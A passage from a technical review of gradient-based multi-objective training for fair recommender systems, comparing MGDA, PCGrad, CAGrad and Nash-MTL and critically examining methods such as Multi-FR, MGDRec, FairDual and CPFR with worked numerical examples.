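with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. In the example, this is (−3, 1)·(−1, 1)/10 = 0.4. The limits apply when one gradient is short and the other points in a similar direction. With gradients of (1, 0) and (3, 1), the formula gives 1.4, so MGDA follows the first gradient alone, and the second loss improves three times as fast anyway.

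With three or more objectives there is no such formula, and Sener and Koltun use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which some re-rankers also use to maximise welfare:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the objective that the current direction improves most slowly.
3. Use the two-objective formula to find the shortest vector between the current direction and that objective's gradient, and shift the weights accordingly.
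4. Repeat until the weights barely change.

Suppose the fairness loss in the example is for users, and the platform adds a loss for producer exposure with a gradient of (1, 2). The loop then runs as follows:

| Round | Weights (accuracy / users / producers) | Direction | Slowest to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | (0.67, 1.00) | User fairness |
| 1 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | (0, 1.00) | Accuracy |
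| 2 | 0.36 / 0.48 / 0.16 | (0.40, 0.80) | User fairness |
| 3 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.13 | (0.12, 0.84) | Accuracy |
| Limit | 0.40 / 0.60 / 0 | (0.20, 0.60) | Accuracy and user fairness |

The weight on producer exposure falls to zero because the direction chosen for the other two objectives already improves it at a rate of 1.4. An objective with a low weight in MGDA can therefore still improve. The table also shows that stopping too early is risky, since the direction after round 1 leaves accuracy unchanged.

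The loop needs only the dot products between gradients, which for three objectives fit in a three-by-three table, even if the model has millions of parameters. Computing the gradients takes the most computation, because each loss needs its own backward pass through the model. Sener and Koltun avoid these separate full passes when the objectives share most of a network and have separate output layers. They compute the weights from gradients with respect to the network's internal representation of the data. In a test with 40 image-labelling tasks, this cut training time from 430 hours to 16. Recommenders don't always have this structure. *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposes Multi-FR, a two-sided method that computes a full gradient for each loss because every loss depends on the same user and item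 vectors and none has parameters of its own.

### The choice of units

MGDA needs no weights from the platform, but the platform's choice of units for each loss still affects the compromise. Suppose a team multiplies the accuracy loss by 10, for example by summing the errors over ten recommendations instead of averaging them. The accuracy gradient becomes (20, 0), its weight falls from 0.4 to about 0.05, and the direction becomes (0.05, 0.95). Both losses improve at a rate of 0.90 in the new units, but accuracy improves at 0.09 in the original units, so fairness improves ten times as fast.

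Multiplying a loss by 10 gives it more influence in a weighted sum but less in MGDA. MGDA equalises the rates at which the losses fall, so a scaled-up loss needs less real improvement to fall as fast as the others. Scaling up the accuracy loss therefore gives accuracy less protection.

Désidéri's group knew about this problem. Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, describe the scaling factors in a later version of MGDA as "very important but arbitrary". The usual repair is to normalise the gradients. Milojković, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, divide each gradient by the value of its loss at the start of training:

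$$\hat g_i = \frac{g_i}{L_i(\text{start})}$$

Multiplying a loss by 10 now has no effect, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by 10. On film and book data, Milojković and colleagues found that MGDA without normalisation did about as well as a model trained only for relevance. With normalisation, MGDA gave the best balance of relevance and revenue among the methods they compared. Normalisation also greatly improved an ordinary weighted sum, so part of the benefit comes from the scaling and not from MGDA.

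Normalisation replaces one choice of units with another. If the accuracy loss starts at 2 and the fairness loss at 0.5, the normalised gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 2), and the MGDA direction is (0.31, 0.46). This reduces the accuracy loss at a rate of 0.62 and the fairness loss at 0.15 in the original units, so each falls by the same percentage of its starting value. The method therefore treats cutting one loss by 1% of its initial value as worth the same as cutting the other by 1%. Milojković and colleagues treat the initial loss as the maximum and expect values to run from 0 to 1 after scaling. But some losses can't get close to 0, and for those the starting value overstates how much they can improve.

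The starting point also affects how quickly each objective improves. Milojković and colleagues began with a model trained for relevance, then trained it to recommend more documentaries. If the initial relevance loss is low, dividing the relevance gradient by that loss makes the gradient longer, which slows improvement in relevance relative to the other objective. The researchers also had to limit the weights to stop the model from learning to recommend only documentaries. Such limits can rule out the shortest vector, which removes the guarantee that every loss improves.

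Another option is to divide each gradient by its own length. This also removes the units, but an objective that is almost fully optimised then counts as much as one that is far from optimised. Normalisation is optional in Multi-FR, so two teams could run the same published method and aim for different compromises.

### Stationary points that are not optimal

MGDA stops when *d* is zero. Some weighted average of the gradients is then zero, and the model is at a Pareto stationary point. No step from there can improve every loss to first order, because it would also have to improve every weighted average of the losses, including the one whose gradient is zero.

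Every Pareto optimal point is stationary, because otherwise MGDA could improve all the losses. But a stationary point may be far from optimal. Consider a model with a single parameter *x* and the losses

$$L_{\text{accuracy}} = (x^2-1)^2 + \tfrac{x}{2} + 1 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{fairness}} = x^2$$

The accuracy loss has two valleys, a shallow one near *x* = 1 and a deeper one near *x* = −1. At *x* = 0.8, the accuracy gradient is −0.65 and the fairness gradient is 1.6. They point in opposite directions, so weights of 0.71 and 0.29 cancel them and MGDA stops. Both losses are lower at *x* = −0.7, where accuracy loss is 0.91 instead of 1.53 and fairness loss is 0.49 instead of 0.64, but every small step from 0.8 makes one of them worse.

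Fliege and colleagues note that when the losses are convex, with no separate valleys, the method reaches a weakly Pareto optimal point. No other point improves *every* loss, but one may improve a single loss without worsening the others. Suppose the accuracy loss is *x*² and the fairness loss is (*y* − 1)². The two don't compete, since both are lowest at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. If training starts at *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 0, the accuracy gradient is only a tenth as long as the fairness gradient, so MGDA gives it 99% of the weight. With small steps, *x* approaches 0 while *y* reaches only about 0.005. The accuracy gradient then vanishes and training stops with almost all of the unfairness remaining.

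Ta (2024) finds that such points are common when several agents learn together and that shrinking gradients make MGDA less effective, but considers the problem minor in other settings. It could still matter for a recommender that has already been trained for accuracy, because its accuracy gradient is already small when MGDA starts.

Some papers claim more than the theory supports. Wu, Ma and colleagues state that Multi-FR's final solution is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal, but elsewhere they say it is Pareto stationary and optimal only "under mild assumptions". Sener and Koltun also refer to a Pareto optimal solution in their abstract, but their theorem establishes only stationarity. Neural networks usually have non-convex losses, so it is safer to claim only Pareto stationarity.

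### Bias from mini-batches

Computing exact gradients would require a pass through all the data at every step, so in practice models learn from mini-batches, small random samples that give noisy estimates of the gradients. Milojković and colleagues see the noise as an advantage because it can help the model escape a bad stationary point. The noise averages out over many steps when the weights are fixed, but not with MGDA, which computes the weights from the same noisy batch as the gradients.

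Suppose half the batches give an accuracy gradient of (2, 2) and the other half give (2, −2), while the fairness gradient is always (−1, 1). The average accuracy gradient is still (2, 0).

- In the first kind of batch, the accuracy weight is 0.2 and the direction is (−0.4, 1.2).
- In the second kind, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so MGDA finds a stationary point and doesn't move.

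The average direction is (−0.2, 0.6). Under the true gradients, this direction improves fairness at a rate of 0.8 but worsens accuracy at a rate of 0.4, even though no step increases either loss on its own batch. Fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would have given an average direction of (0.2, 0.6).

The noise makes gradients look longer than they are. The true accuracy gradient has a squared length of 4, but its estimate in every batch has a squared length of 8. Since MGDA gives less weight to longer gradients, the accuracy weight averages 0.27 instead of 0.4. In a real recommender, the bias may more often lower the fairness weight, because a batch can contain very few members of a small group. Multi-FR recomputes its weights for each batch, with a batch size of 1,024.

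Larger batches reduce the bias but take more computing. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) instead keeps a running average of each objective's gradient and uses it to set the weights, so that no single batch has much influence. A third correction estimates each squared length by multiplying gradients from two independent batches. In the example, the product is 8 when the batches are of the same kind and 0 when they differ, so it averages 4, the correct value. Individual estimates are still very noisy, so the weights have to change slowly. Sener and Koltun suggest that their shortcut makes the weights more stable, because the internal representation has far fewer dimensions than the full parameter set and so accumulates less error.

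### Three other ways to combine gradients

PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, edits the gradients instead of weighting them. If two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

In the example, the accuracy gradient becomes (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1) and the fairness gradient becomes (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 2), improves accuracy at a rate of 2 and fairness at a rate of 1. PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. With more than two objectives, it compares each gradient with the others in random order, and a later edit can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses, the method reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. *Conflict-Averse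 Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad is hard to analyse in general because it has no clear objective at each step.

That paper's own method, CAGrad, stays close to the average gradient $g_0$. Within a certain distance of it, CAGrad chooses the direction that does most for the worst-off objective:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert d-g_0\rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert$$

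With *c* = 0, this is ordinary averaging, and as *c* grows, the direction approaches that of MGDA. In the example, *c* = 0.2 gives the direction (0.4, 0.6), which improves accuracy at a rate of 0.8 and fairness at 0.2. With *c* = 0.5, the direction is (0.25, 0.75) and both improve at 0.5. When *c* is below 1, the method still moves toward a stationary point of the average loss, which MGDA does not, but it lacks MGDA's guarantee that every step helps every objective.

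Nash-MTL, from *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treats each step as a negotiation between the objectives. Among directions of a given length, it picks the one with the largest product of improvement rates, or equivalently the largest sum of their logarithms:

$$\max_{d}\ \sum_i \log(g_i\cdot d) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert d\rVert\le \text{a fixed length}$$

This is the same idea as the Nash welfare that Tomita and Yokoyama use for dating platforms, applied to training steps instead of people. Multiplying a loss by 10 only adds log 10 to the sum, so it doesn't change the best direction. At the solution, each objective's weight is inversely proportional to its rate of improvement. In the example, the direction is proportional to (0.54, 1.31).

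The table shows what happens to each rule when the accuracy loss is multiplied by 10. All rates are in the original units. Only the ratio within each pair matters, because the step size can make up for differences in length.

| Rule | Accuracy and fairness rates | After multiplying the accuracy loss by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.00 and 0 | 19.0 and −9.0 |
| MGDA | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.09 and 0.90 |
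| PCGrad | 2.00 and 1.00 | 20.0 and 1.0 |
| CAGrad (*c* = 0.5) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 12.3 and −2.3 |
| Nash-MTL | 1.08 and 0.77 | 1.08 and 0.77 |

The larger accuracy loss shifts MGDA's step towards fairness, but shifts those of PCGrad and CAGrad towards accuracy. CAGrad makes fairness worse, because the average gradient now points so strongly towards accuracy that no direction within the allowed distance of it improves both objectives. Only Nash-MTL is unaffected, but with two objectives it always takes the direction halfway between the two gradients, regardless of how much each objective matters to the platform.

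## What happens when accuracy and both kinds of fairness are trained together?

Gradient methods need a loss that responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Measures such as NDCG and exposure depend on the order of a sorted list, which small changes usually leave the same. Suppose a model scores songs A, B and C at 2.0, 1.5 and 0. Raising B's score to 1.6 brings it closer to first place but doesn't change the order, so NDCG and exposure stay the same and their gradients are zero. Once B's score passes 2.0, B moves to first place and both measures change abruptly.

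### Smooth ranks

An item's rank is 1 plus the number of items with higher scores. A smooth rank replaces each of these yes-or-no comparisons with a sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which rises gradually from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde r_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_j-l_i}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $l_i$ is the score of item *i*, and the temperature τ sets how gradual the comparison is. The three songs have these ranks:

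| Song | Score | Exact rank | Smooth rank, τ = 1 | Smooth rank, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2.70 | 3.00 |

With τ = 1, the comparison with A adds 0.62 to B's rank and the comparison with C adds 0.18, so B's smooth rank is 1.80. Raising B's score to 1.6 now improves its rank by 0.04, so the gradient is no longer zero. With τ = 0.1, the ranks are almost exact, but the same change improves B's rank by only 0.01. A lower temperature therefore makes the ranks more accurate but weakens the training signal for items whose scores are far apart. Using smooth ranks in the formula for NDCG or exposure gives a version that gradient descent can improve.

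### Random rankings that still have gradients

Producer fairness usually needs a randomised ranking policy as well. One such policy, the Plackett-Luce model, fills the list from the top and draws each item with a probability that depends on its score:

$$P(i \text{ is next}) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_{j \text{ not yet placed}} e^{l_j}}$$

The three songs have 57%, 35% and 8% chances of coming first. If A comes first, B has an 82% chance of coming second.

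An easier way to draw an order from this model is to add Gumbel noise to each item's score and sort the items from highest to lowest. The noise is −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each item. This method produces every order with exactly its Plackett-Luce probability. If the noise for A, B and C is −0.19, 1.03 and 0.37, their noisy scores are 1.81, 2.53 and 0.37, so B comes first.

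The noise doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so raising a song's score by 0.1 also raises its noisy score by 0.1. Replacing the final sort with smooth ranks then gives a random ranking with a usable gradient.

Policy gradients, a method from reinforcement learning, avoid smoothing altogether. The system draws actual rankings, gives each one a reward *R*, and makes the better ones more likely:

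$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(r)\,\nabla \log \pi(r)\big]$$

Suppose a list has one slot, the system draws song B, and the reward is one point above average. The update raises B's score by 0.65 and lowers A's by 0.57 and C's by 0.08, each multiplied by the step size. The reward can be any measure, including exact NDCG. But each draw gives only one number for a whole ranking, so the gradient estimates are noisy and training may need many draws. *Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses reinforcement learning. Its method, MoFIR, trains a single network that takes the weights on utility and fairness as an input, so one training run can approximate the whole Pareto front.

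### Training for clicks and sales

Earlier multi-objective recommenders often did not need ranks. PE-LTR, which Lin and colleagues developed for Alibaba in 2019, trains a shop's recommender on clicks and the value of sales. *A Data-Centric Multi-Objective Learning Framework for Responsible Recommendation Systems* (2023) describes a method of this kind that builds on MGDA and finds the weights in two steps, by relaxing the shortest-vector problem into a least-squares problem with no negative weights. Lin and colleagues then choose the solution whose worst objective is the least bad, a rule Multi-FR later adopted.

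Milojković and colleagues' 2020 method, MGDRec, trains a recommender for both relevance and revenue. Its revenue loss is the ordinary prediction error multiplied by the item's price, so an error on a €60 book counts twelve times as much as one on a €5 book. They tested it on film ratings from 132,580 users, with prices taken from Amazon, and on book ratings from 93,976 users. The recommender was Multi-VAE, a neural network trained to compress each user's history and then reconstruct it.

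Milojković and colleagues chose, from the solutions that training produced, the one nearest to an ideal point that combines the best recall and the best revenue any model reached. Recall is the share of a user's test items that appear in the recommended list. For lists of 20, their method reached a recall of 0.418 on films and 0.285 on books. Their revenue measure counts every relevant recommendation as a sale at full price, so it doesn't measure how much a shop would earn.

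The documentary test is closer to producer fairness, because the model has to show items that most users wouldn't choose. The researchers started from a model trained for relevance and added small positive values for documentaries to users' preference data. They say that the method beat the relevance-only model on relevance, but also that the extra documentaries slightly reduced relevance. Neither the PE-LTR nor the MGDRec experiments measure whether some groups of users get worse recommendations than others.

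### The losses in Multi-FR

Multi-FR adds fairness for both users and producers. It first appeared in Wu's master's thesis, *Balancing Fairness in Multi-stakeholder Recommendation via Multi-Objective Optimization* (2021), and then in a 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues. The model represents each user and each item by a list of 50 numbers, and an item's relevance score for a user is the dot product of their lists.

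The accuracy loss compares pairs of items. For a user *u*, it takes an item $i^+$ that the user chose and an item $i^-$ that the user didn't choose, and penalises the model unless the chosen one scores well above the other:

$$L_{\text{accuracy}} = -\sum \ln \sigma\big(x_{u i^+}-x_{u i^-}\big) + \text{a penalty on large parameters}$$

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the loss for the pair is 0.37. If they are the other way round, it is 1.17.

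The user loss compares groups, such as women and men or seven age bands. For each group *G*, Multi-FR averages its members' NDCG for lists of one item, two items and so on up to 20, and puts the 20 averages into a vector $s^G$. The loss is the mean squared distance between these vectors over all pairs of groups:

$$L_{\text{users}} = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}}\sum_{G<H}\lVert s^{G}-s^{H}\rVert^2$$

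Suppose women's averages for the first three list lengths are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27, while men's are 0.34, 0.31 and 0.29. The differences are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and their squares add up to 0.0029. Including every length matters because two groups can have the same NDCG over 20 items even if one gets much better results in the first few slots, where people look most.

The published formula for smooth NDCG uses the model's own relevance score for each item instead of the user's recorded choice. If the code does the same, training narrows the gap in predicted satisfaction between the groups, which may differ from the gap in the test data.

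The producer loss compares each item group's average exposure, $\epsilon_g$, with a target, $\epsilon_g^*$:

$$L_{\text{producers}} = \sum_g (\epsilon_g-\epsilon_g^*)^2$$

Attention falls by a constant factor γ from one position to the next, and Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 0.8. They set the target by dividing the exposure in the top positions equally among the items a user chose in the training data, and the remaining exposure equally among all other items.

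For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and there are four films, so the positions have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A group of users all like drama P and comedy Q but not drama R or comedy S. The target is 0.375 each for P and Q and 0.094 each for R and S, so both genres have a target average of 0.234. If everyone sees the order P-Q-R-S, dramas average 0.313 and comedies 0.156, and the loss is 0.012. Showing half the users P-Q-R-S and the other half Q-P-S-R reduces the loss to 0.

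Multi-FR averages exposure over the users in a batch before comparing it with the target, so a genre that men see too often and women too rarely can count as fair. The target exposure is also higher for item groups that users saw and clicked more often in the past.

The temperature must also be chosen carefully here. To rank items at random, Multi-FR turns their noisy scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and computes smooth ranks from those probabilities. With 1,682 films, the average probability is about 0.0006. At a temperature of 0.1, a film with a probability of 0.002 is treated as almost tied with one at 0.001. Wu and colleagues chose among temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

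### Training and choosing a run

Training repeats the following steps for each batch:

1. Score the items for the users in the batch and compute smooth ranks, with Gumbel noise for the producer losses.
2. Compute each loss and its gradient with respect to all user and item vectors.
3. Use MGDA to find the weights that give the shortest combined gradient.
4. Move the user and item vectors one step against this combined gradient.

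Wu and colleagues stop training when recall on a validation set hasn't improved for 50 checks in a row. This rule depends only on accuracy, so the model may still be some distance from a Pareto stationary point when training ends.

They run the whole procedure five times and keep the run whose largest loss is smallest. This is meant to keep any objective from doing very badly, but it compares losses in different units. Suppose one run has an accuracy loss of 0.60, a user loss of 0.10 and a producer loss of 0.05, and another has 0.58, 0.30 and 0.20. They would keep the second run, because 0.58 is less than 0.60, even though its user loss is three times as large and its producer loss four times as large. If one loss is always the largest, the others have no influence on the choice.

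### Results on films and music

The tests used three datasets. MovieLens100K has 943 users and 1,682 films, MovieLens1M has 5,805 users and 3,574 films after filtering, and a Last.fm sample has 19,234 listeners and 9,703 items. For films, Multi-FR optimized accuracy, gender fairness and genre fairness together. For music, it optimized accuracy, age fairness and fairness between five popularity groups.

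Wu and colleagues applied Multi-FR to three base models. BPRMF is matrix factorisation with the pairwise loss above, WRMF is matrix factorisation with a weighted squared error, and NGCF is a neural network that also learns from indirect links between users and items. For comparison, they re-ranked each base model's results with FairRec, TFROM and the linear programme by Singh and Joachims. The table shows the results for BPRMF. The gaps are the user and producer losses defined above, so smaller gaps are better.

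| Data and method | NDCG | User gap | Producer gap | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MovieLens100K, ten items** | | | | |
| Base model | 0.2637 | 1.358 | 1.213 | 0.692 |
| Linear programme | 0.2473 | 1.210 | 1.002 | 0.656 |
| FairRec | 0.2495 | 1.363 | 0.936 | 0.633 |
| TFROM | 0.2481 | 1.170 | 0.922 | 0.614 |
| Multi-FR | 0.2516 | 0.988 | 0.824 | 0.603 |
| **Last.fm, twenty items** | | | | |
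| Base model | 0.1892 | 1.366 | 1.310 | 0.816 |
| Linear programme | 0.1888 | 1.254 | 1.375 | 0.801 |
| FairRec | 0.1872 | 1.344 | 1.163 | 0.752 |
| TFROM | 0.1836 | 1.276 | 1.152 | 0.750 |
| Multi-FR | 0.1726 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.743 |

On MovieLens100K, Multi-FR reduced the user gap by 27% and the producer gap by 32%, while recall fell from 0.2152 to 0.2055. Both gaps are squared distances, so the underlying differences in recommendation quality and exposure fell by less, about 15% and 18%. Multi-FR beat all three re-rankers on accuracy and on every fairness measure in the table.

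The results on Last.fm are less favourable. Multi-FR again had the smallest gaps, but its NDCG fell by 9%, compared with 3% for TFROM. Its recall fell by only 3%, so the lists contained nearly as many relevant items as before but ranked them lower. Multi-FR had the lowest recall and NDCG of the five methods there with all three base models and both list lengths, although Wu and colleagues describe its accuracy as "nearly identical" to that of the other methods.

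Multi-FR had the smallest user and producer gaps in all 18 combinations of dataset, base model and list length. This is a strong result, but these gaps are also the losses that Multi-FR is trained to minimise. The other methods are designed for different goals, and none is designed to equalise results for women and men. FairRec guarantees a minimum exposure and limits envy, TFROM is designed to give each individual user the same NDCG, and the linear programme does not account for users.

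The Gini index is a more neutral test because no method in the table optimises it directly. Multi-FR lowered it by 13% on MovieLens100K and 9% on Last.fm, compared with 11% and 8% for TFROM. Training for fairness still does better, but its lead is much smaller than the headline gaps. On MovieLens100K, popular films still filled 80% of the slots under Multi-FR, down from 90% under the base model.

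The published gaps are also too large for the printed formula. Each of the Last.fm popularity groups has about 1,940 items, which together can receive at most five units of exposure per user. Average exposure in a group therefore can't exceed 0.003, so a squared difference of 1.31 is impossible. Wu and colleagues must have rescaled the values somehow. The percentage changes are still meaningful if they rescaled every method's results in the same way.

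The choice of base model can affect user fairness more than fairness training does. NGCF was the most accurate base model on all three datasets and had the largest user gaps. On MovieLens1M with ten-item lists, NGCF trained with Multi-FR still had a larger user gap (1.85) than BPRMF without fairness training (1.52). But NGCF's NDCG was much higher, at 0.283 against 0.236.

Training on more fairness losses takes longer. With accuracy and all four fairness losses (gender, age, popularity and genre), BPRMF took 20 minutes to train on MovieLens100K, 7 hours on MovieLens1M and 46 hours on Last.fm. Wu and colleagues say that each additional loss adds less time than the one before. That holds on the MovieLens data, but on Last.fm the fourth fairness loss added about 12 hours, roughly twice as much as the third. The Last.fm figure is also odd because it includes a genre loss, yet the paper lists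 no genres for that dataset. The paper reports how long training with all four losses took, but not how fair or accurate the resulting recommendations were.

None of the three datasets identifies producers, so items stand in for them. A fair share of exposure for dramas doesn't guarantee a fair share for a small studio that makes them, because one large studio could receive most of the exposure. Wu and colleagues plan to collect data on who made each film and to handle combinations of attributes, such as race and gender.

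### Users who like variety

Producer fairness requires some users to accept less relevant items, which some mind more than others. The 2018 paper *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* observes that some users have a strong interest in certain providers while others are open to many. It argues that more diverse lists should go to users who tolerate them well.

*Multi-stakeholder recommendations system with deep learning-based diversity personalization and multi-objective optimization* applies this idea in a multi-objective framework. The system learns users' and producers' preferences across item categories, including unstated ones, and personalises how varied each user's recommendations are. It then looks for a compromise between users' interests and producers' wish to promote a wider range of items.

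In Multi-FR, by contrast, the producer loss applies equally to all users, so a listener who only wants jazz may be shown as much music from other genres as someone who enjoys everything. Matching variety to each user's tastes could reduce the total loss of relevance, although new users' tastes may again look broader than they are.

### Fairness losses and small batches

Noisy batches can bias the weights that MGDA computes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* that they can also distort a fairness loss itself. The researchers aim to limit the loss of the worst-off group of items, which they prove is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum in which each group's total loss is raised to a power. For any power above 1, splitting the data into batches changes this sum.

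For example, if losses are squared, a group with a total loss of 4 should contribute 4² = 16. If the same loss is split evenly between two batches, the group contributes only 2² + 2² = 8, and with four batches it contributes 4. The paper calls this difference a Jensen gap. It can also change how much weight each group gets. If groups A and B both have a total loss of 4, but A's is spread evenly over four batches and B's all falls in one, A contributes 4 and B contributes 16. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, training ended further from the best solution when batches were smaller or there were more groups.

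Multi-FR has a related problem because it squares differences between batch averages. If two age groups get equally good recommendations overall, but one batch shows a gap of 0.1 favoring one group and the next shows the same gap favoring the other, the squared gap is 0.01 both times. Training then penalizes the model for a difference that exists only in the samples.

The paper's remedy, FairDual, multiplies each group's ordinary prediction loss by a weight:

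$$L = \sum_g s_g L_g, \qquad s_g = 1-\mu_g$$

For fixed weights this is a plain sum, so splitting it into batches doesn't distort it. $\mu_g$ is a dual variable like those that online re-rankers use. FairDual updates it with momentum after each batch. To reduce computation, it estimates each group's ranking scores from a random sample of items and uses a frozen copy of the item model that it refreshes at intervals.

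Xu and colleagues prove that the Jensen gap under FairDual is at most proportional to 1/√*B*, where *B* is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves this bound. They say this requires a learning rate η proportional to 1/√*B*, but the printed formula gives the result only if η is proportional to √*B*. This is probably a slip, because a larger η makes the steps smaller in their algorithm. The bound also grows with the square of the number of groups, which could make it very loose on a platform with thousands of producers.

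The main tests used BigRec, a recommender built on a large language model, on data about news articles, Amazon books and Amazon electronics. Accuracy is NDCG in five-item lists, and the fairness score measures how well the worst-off 20% of item groups rank. Both are percentages, and higher is better. The baselines are other methods that reweight or resample the training data.

| Data | Accuracy: no fairness / best rival / FairDual | Fairness: no fairness / best rival / FairDual |
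|---|---|---|
| News | 1.02 / 1.11 / 1.15 | 1.63 / 2.25 / 2.82 |
| Books | 2.99 / 2.94 / 3.11 | 8.44 / 8.68 / 8.90 |
| Electronics | 4.61 / 4.65 / 5.08 | 0.26 / 0.27 / 0.31 |

FairDual improved both accuracy and fairness on all three datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to reduced popularity bias, the model's tendency to favour items that are already popular. On the news data, accuracy rose as the fairness weight increased from 0 to 5 and fell at higher weights. A moderate amount of fairness training may therefore improve a model that relies too heavily on popularity. But BigRec was trained on only 1,024 examples because training it takes a lot of compute, and a model trained on more data might gain less. FairDual also addresses fairness only between groups of items and has no loss for fairness between users.

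### Should users who contribute more get better recommendations?

Multi-FR is designed to give every group of users equally good recommendations. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027) question this goal in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*. Users supply the data a recommender learns from, and some supply far more than others. If a platform achieves equality by giving its most active users worse recommendations, they have less reason to keep contributing.

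Their method, CPFR, first trains an ordinary model and records three signals for each user in the early stages: the number of interactions, how well the model predicts them, and how strongly they change the model's parameters. After putting the signals on a common scale, it averages them into a contribution score and sorts users into groups, for example ten on MovieLens100K. It then trains a new model on accuracy and two fairness losses. One penalises differences in prediction loss between users in the same group. The other penalises any group that does worse than the group just below it in contribution:

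$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{j}\max\big(0,\ \bar\ell_j-\bar\ell_{j+1}\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell_j$ is the average prediction loss of group *j*, with groups ordered from highest to lowest contribution. If three groups have losses of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.50, the penalty is 0.05, because the top group's loss is 0.05 higher than the middle group's. CPFR combines the three objectives using MoCo, the method from *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* that keeps running averages of the gradients.

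A small game-theory model supports the case for incentives. Four identical users each choose how much data *c* to supply, and supplying it reduces that user's payoff by *c*²/2. Overall recommendation quality is the square root of the total contribution. If all users get the same quality, each contributes 0.16 and overall quality is 0.79. If quality is proportional to contribution, each user contributes 0.58 and overall quality rises to 1.52. Because they are competing for a larger share, users then contribute more than the 0.40 or so that would be best for them, but they are still better off than under equal treatment. The model doesn't cover people who have little data to give, because all its users are identical.

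Users with low contribution scores are the main reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a user may contribute little because they are new, have limited access or want privacy, and they say that service shouldn't fall below a reasonable minimum. However, none of CPFR's losses enforces a minimum. The contribution score is also debatable, because interactions that the model predicts badly tend to change its parameters more. Two of the score's three signals may therefore partly cancel out, leaving it mostly dependent on how active a user is.

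The researchers tested CPFR with three base models on two MovieLens datasets and on Amazon office products. Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that contribution and recommendation quality are uncorrelated. With a neural base model (NCF) on MovieLens100K, alignment rose from 0.49 to 0.56 while NDCG fell from 0.363 to 0.346. An alignment of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.12, and the standard deviations across the five runs were 0.08 and 0.13, so the improvement could be chance. The largest gain, from 0.34 to 0.58, came with DeepFM as the base model, also on MovieLens100K, but on MovieLens1M its alignment stayed at 0.74.

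CPFR had a better combined score than the ordinary model in all nine tests, although its NDCG was lower each time. The combined score multiplies NDCG by alignment and then reduces the result when users in the same group get recommendations of unequal quality. As with Multi-FR, the method is trained to improve what the main measure scores, which gives it an advantage. Zhang and colleagues also used the combined score to choose every method's settings, which makes the comparison more even but doesn't remove that advantage. CPFR has no producer loss, so these tests can't show how rewarding active users would affect producers' exposure.

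## Do adaptive weights beat fixed ones, and who chooses the compromise?

A team that trains on a weighted sum of losses has to choose the weights before training starts, while MGDA recalculates them at every step. Wu and colleagues prefer MGDA in Multi-FR because finding good fixed weights takes many training runs and one set of weights may not suit every stage of training. *Curriculum Approximate Unlearning for Session-based Recommendation* (2025), which uses MGDA to make a recommender forget part of its training data while keeping its accuracy, also calls manual tuning suboptimal.

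The evidence that adaptive weights lead to better models than fixed weights is weak. Adaptive weights also don't spare the platform from choosing a compromise between the objectives.

### The comparison with grid search

Grid search trains a separate model for each of a range of fixed weights and compares the results. Wu and colleagues tested this method against MGDA on all three of Multi-FR's datasets, with BPRMF as the base model. They trained on accuracy and only one fairness loss at a time, so the grid search had to vary only the weight on accuracy. In their plots, Multi-FR clearly outperforms grid search.

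The two sets of points aren't comparable, though, because each grid point is the average of five runs, while each Multi-FR point is one run that Wu and colleagues selected from five. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs beats the average by 1.16 standard deviations, even when all five use the same method. They selected runs by their largest loss, so the advantage may not show fully on both axes. But averaging also puts the grid at a disadvantage, because the average of runs that end at different points on a curved front lies behind that front. A fairer test would have selected the grid runs by the same rule.

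A grid search also takes the least computing when there are only two losses. In steps of 0.1, there are 9 ways to divide the weight between two losses, 36 for three and 126 for five. With three losses, one for accuracy and one for fairness to each side, a single Multi-FR run on the Last.fm data took 28 hours. The usual five runs take about six days, whereas trying all 36 fixed settings once would take three weeks even if each run took half as long. MGDA could save a lot of computing here, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with a grid for more than two losses.

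### Tests on images, translation and molecules

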